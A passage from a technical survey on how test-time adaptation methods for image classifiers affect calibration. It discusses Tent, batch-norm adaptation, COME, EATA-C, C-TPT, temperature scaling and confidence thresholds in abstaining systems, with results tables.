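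Entropy minimization raises a model's confidence. If the model starts out underconfident, this brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. Whether the adapted model ends up overconfident depends on its initial calibration, the number of steps and how much accuracy improves. *MIRA* (2026) reports that on severe fog, a ResNet-34 adapted with Tent stayed overconfident throughout the stream, while an EfficientNet-B0 stayed underconfident.

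### What recomputed statistics do to calibration

BN adaptation has no loss that favors confidence, so it isolates the effect of new normalization statistics on calibration. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and a dataset of advertising clicks in which they randomized a growing share of the features. They compared single networks, ensembles of ten networks, and single networks corrected by temperature scaling.

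For single networks, recomputing the normalization statistics improved both accuracy and calibration under distribution shift. An adapted ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error of 60.3 on ImageNet-C. Batches of about 100 images were enough, and reusing the statistics from the first batch of each corruption worked nearly as well as recomputing them for every batch. Even with 19 corruptions mixed together, the adapted network was better calibrated than the original.

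Nado and colleagues argue that a distribution shift can push values inside the network outside the range seen in training, where the later layers may produce large logits and unjustified confidence. Dividing by the batch's own standard deviation removes any extra spread, so normalization acts like a temperature that adjusts to each batch. On ImageNet-C, they found that recomputing the statistics slightly lowered confidence and raised accuracy at each confidence level.

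An ordinary network did worse with statistics recomputed in only its last batch-normalization layer than with stored statistics throughout. But a network built with a single normalization layer, just before the classifier, kept most of the calibration gain.

The benefit depends on the shift and the model, as the next table shows.

| Test set and model | Accuracy (%), stored statistics | Accuracy (%), recomputed | ECE, stored statistics | ECE, recomputed |
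|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, ten ResNet-50s | 65.5 | 62.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 40.7 | 29.0 |

On ImageNet-V2, the single network became less accurate but better calibrated. Nado and colleagues also found that its Brier score got worse. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it depends on both accuracy and calibration. On ImageNet-A, calibration improved by almost 12 points, but the model remained badly overconfident. Its accuracy was 2%, while its mean confidence must still have been about 31%.

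For ensembles, the new statistics raised the ECE on ImageNet-C too, although accuracy and the Brier score improved. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the choice of bins. Another possibility is that averaging ten predictions already lowers confidence, and lowering it further makes the ensemble underconfident.

Recomputing normalization statistics failed most clearly on an EfficientNet trained with 300 million additional images, where it harmed both accuracy and calibration. The stored statistics probably already covered images resembling the corrupted ones, and statistics from a small test batch were a poor replacement.

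### Measurements after Tent and later methods

Tan and colleagues measured several methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In the table, Tent restarts from the source model for each corruption and MEMO restarts for each image, while SAR, EATA, CoTTA and EATA-C adapt through all 15 corruptions without restarting.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer accuracy (%) | Transformer ECE |
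|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| BN adaptation | 33.7 | 2.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Tent | 43.1 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 8.8 |
| SAR | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| CoTTA | 38.8 | 29.3 | 50.5 | 27.6 |
| MEMO | 23.1 | 19.5 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 5.1 |

Tent improved the ResNet-50's calibration overall. Recomputing the normalization statistics lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) by about 10 points, but minimizing entropy then raised it by almost 6. Comparing Tent only with the source model would hide this increase. The transformer has no batch statistics to recompute, so it got no such benefit, and Tent raised its ECE slightly.

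The entropy steps harmed calibration most on corruptions where accuracy stayed low. On the contrast corruption, the ResNet-50 was 30.0% accurate after Tent, and its ECE was 21.9 points, compared with 7.6 for BN adaptation. On fog, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, Tent had a slightly lower ECE than BN adaptation. The recomputed statistics may have left the network underconfident on these four, but ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

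Methods that don't rely on entropy minimization can also become overconfident. CoTTA relies on a teacher instead, and its ECE on the ResNet-50 rose from 3.6 on the first corruption to 35.9 on the last. Overconfidence can occur even when a method takes few steps. MEMO takes one step per image before resetting, yet it raised the transformer's ECE from 7.5 to 35.6.

Han and colleagues also found that every method they tested on ImageNet-C lowered the error and raised the ECE. The source model had an error of 55.8% and an ECE of 5.3 points. Tent had an error of 51.0% and an ECE of 12.6 points. Their own method, ranked entropy minimization, had the lowest error, 39.2%, and the lowest ECE of the adapted models, 8.7 points, so a more accurate method is not necessarily less calibrated.

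### COME: uncertain evidence and a limit on the logits

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, replace the entropy loss with one that includes the option of not choosing a class. They interpret the logits as evidence and use them to define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With K classes and S = Σ exp(z_k), the belief in class k and the remaining uncertainty are

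b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S

u = K / S

The beliefs and u add up to one. For the earlier logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1. The beliefs are 0.6 for truck, 0.1 for bus and 0 for car, and u is 0.3. The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is the ordinary softmax output (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), so the method works with an existing classifier.

COME minimizes the entropy of a distribution made up of the class beliefs and an uncertainty mass u. This entropy is low when one class has nearly all the belief, but also when u is close to 1. The model can therefore reduce the loss on a blurred image by raising u instead of making a confident guess.

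One weakness is that u depends on the absolute size of the logits. Adding 2 to all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but cuts u from 0.3 to 0.04. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly train a network to produce an appropriate u.

Trained networks also tend to start with much more belief in the top class than uncertainty, so descent would usually increase that belief. COME therefore treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient can favor a change in the vector's direction but not an increase in its length. In the example the length is 2.07, and at that length the probability of truck could rise from 0.7 to at most 0.86. The limit is not strict, because a change in the shared parameters can still alter the length indirectly. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound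 on confidence, but with 1,000 classes it is practically 100%, so it is not very informative about real networks.

The paper measures how well low confidence identifies errors. It sets a confidence threshold that flags 95% of the wrong predictions, then measures the share of correct ones flagged too. The table gives this false alarm rate for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The paper does not report ECE.

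| Method | Accuracy (%), entropy | Accuracy (%), COME | False alarms (%), entropy | False alarms (%), COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| EATA | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| SAR | 54.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

The source model had an accuracy of 39.8% and a false alarm rate of 67.5%. The false alarm rate depends only on how the model ranks the images by confidence. A model could rank them perfectly and still be far too confident about all of them, so these results don't establish that COME is well calibrated.

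Most of the gain in average accuracy comes from fixing the length of the logits. Tent reached 60.9% with that constraint and the ordinary entropy loss, while the new loss without the constraint reached 52.7%. The new loss mattered more on the hardest corruption, where adding it to the constraint raised accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7%.

COME helped more when half of the images belonged to none of the known classes. With those images counted as errors that should be flagged, it lowered Tent's false alarm rate from 68.3% to 61.6%, compared with 66.3% for the source model.

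### EATA-C: agreement with a smaller network

Tan and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. Model uncertainty comes from imperfect parameters, and adaptation can reduce it. Data uncertainty comes from the image itself, such as a truck that fog almost hides, and no change to the parameters can remove it. Their method, EATA-C, keeps EATA's filters and its penalty on changing important parameters, but replaces the entropy loss:

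1. Run the full network on each image.
2. Run a sub-network that skips some of the layers at random.
3. Move the sub-network's prediction towards a mixture of the two predictions, treating the full network's output as fixed.
4. If both predict the same class, lower the entropy of the sub-network's prediction. If they disagree, raise it.

The two networks share their parameters, so training the smaller one also changes the full one. Suppose the full network gives "truck" a probability of 0.7 and the sub-network gives it 0.5. The target in step 3 lies between these values, so this loss never rewards a probability above 0.7, whereas entropy minimization would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

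In the earlier table, EATA-C had the highest accuracy on both networks. Its ECE was less than half of EATA's, and on the transformer it was also lower than the source model's. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, EATA-C raised the transformer's accuracy from 52.5% to 64.2% and lowered its ECE from 5.0 to 3.9.

Step 3 accounts for most of this. In a test that restarted from the source model for each corruption, the transformer reached 65.6% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.3 with step 3 alone, and 53.4% accuracy and an ECE of 4.1 with step 4 alone. With both steps, it reached 65.9% accuracy and an ECE of 2.5.

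EATA-C infers both kinds of uncertainty from the same comparison, so it separates them less clearly than their names suggest. The networks may disagree because the image is ambiguous or because the skipped layers were important. The experiments used source models trained with randomly skipped layers, and the method may work less well on other models.

### C-TPT: spreading out the class embeddings

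Test-time prompt tuning also minimizes entropy, and it makes CLIP overconfident. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, began by comparing 80 handwritten prompts. Some had similar accuracy but very different calibration errors, and the better-calibrated prompts gave text embeddings that were more spread out. With t_k as the embedding for class k and t̄ as the average over N classes, they define the spread as

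D = (1/N) Σ_k ‖t_k − t̄‖

D is the average distance between the class vectors and their mean. For two classes at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mean is (0.8, 0.4) and D is 0.45. Moving the second class to (0, 1) raises D to 0.71. Among prompts with accuracy close to the best on each dataset, those with a higher D tended to have a lower expected calibration error (ECE). The correlation between D and ECE averaged −0.70 for CLIP with ResNet-50 and −0.76 for CLIP with ViT-B/16.

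C-TPT adds −λD to TPT's loss, so each update spreads the classes apart while making the prediction more confident. The table gives averages for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Accuracy (%), 11 datasets | ECE, 11 datasets | Accuracy (%), four ImageNet variants | ECE, four ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 4.4 | 57.2 | 5.0 |
| TPT | 65.0 | 11.6 | 59.9 | 12.0 |
| TPT with C-TPT | 64.8 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 5.8 |

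C-TPT removes most of the calibration error that TPT adds, with almost no loss of accuracy, but on average the tuned model is still slightly worse calibrated than CLIP without tuning. C-TPT does less well on some datasets, such as satellite images, where the ECE was 7.4 for CLIP without tuning, 21.5 with TPT and 13.2 with C-TPT.

The reason spreading the embeddings lowers confidence is unclear, since moving the classes apart could also widen the gaps between their logits. Yoon and colleagues show plots in which the embeddings from poorly calibrated prompts cluster together regardless of class, which suggests a link but doesn't explain it. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, argue that spread is not the best target and instead push the class embeddings towards right angles to each other. They report lower average calibration errors than earlier methods and, on specialized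 datasets, than unadapted CLIP.

Two recent papers question the entropy loss itself. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) argues that additions to this loss treat only its side effects. Its method moves the prediction for the original image towards a target built from the altered views, and explicitly controls the target's confidence. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines images whose predicted class does not change during adaptation. Accuracy on these images stays the same, so any extra confidence is justified only if CLIP was underconfident about them before adaptation.

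### Why temperature scaling is hard under shift

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the truck prediction changes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The user chooses T to make the correct labels as likely as possible on a held-out labeled set.

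The right temperature T depends on how often the model is wrong, and the test inputs don't contain that information. Suppose a model's mean confidence on foggy images is 80%. If it is right 80% of the time, T might need no change, but if it is right only 50% of the time, T should be much larger. The logits could be identical in both cases. A value of T fitted on clear images works on foggy images only if the fog changes confidence and accuracy together.

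On ImageNet-V2, a temperature fitted on ordinary validation images lowered the ECE of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 only from 8.5 to 8.0. During online adaptation, the model also keeps changing, so a temperature that suits it after 10 batches may not suit it after 500.

A fitted temperature may transfer between datasets more easily with CLIP, where TPT resets the prompt after every image. Yoon and colleagues fitted one temperature to TPT's outputs on labeled ImageNet images and used it on the other datasets. This reduced TPT's calibration error, but C-TPT, which needs no labels, reduced it further on average. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) proposes temperature scaling designed for prompt tuning and reports a good balance of accuracy and calibration, but the method requires extra computation.

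### Systems that abstain or raise alarms

Suppose the car acts on predictions with at least 80% confidence and passes the others to its driver. The table shows one way the earlier rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% could affect 100 images.

| | Predictions the car acts on | Errors among them | Predictions passed to the driver | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 40 | 4 | 60 | 36 |
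| After adaptation | 90 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

Adaptation cuts the total number of errors from 40 to 30, but the car now acts on six times as many wrong predictions. A hospital that sends a radiologist only the scans its model classifies with low confidence would face the same problem. Anyone who adapts such a model would have to choose a new confidence threshold, which normally requires labels.

An alarm that triggers when average confidence drops can miss a collapse of the adapted model, because entropy minimization raises confidence even as accuracy falls. A system could instead monitor the confidence of a frozen copy of the source model run alongside the adapted one. This requires an extra forward pass, and the source model can also be overconfident under distribution shift.

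Better calibration alone would not make low confidence a good detector of errors. Even with COME, catching 95% of the vision transformer's errors meant flagging about two thirds of its correct predictions.
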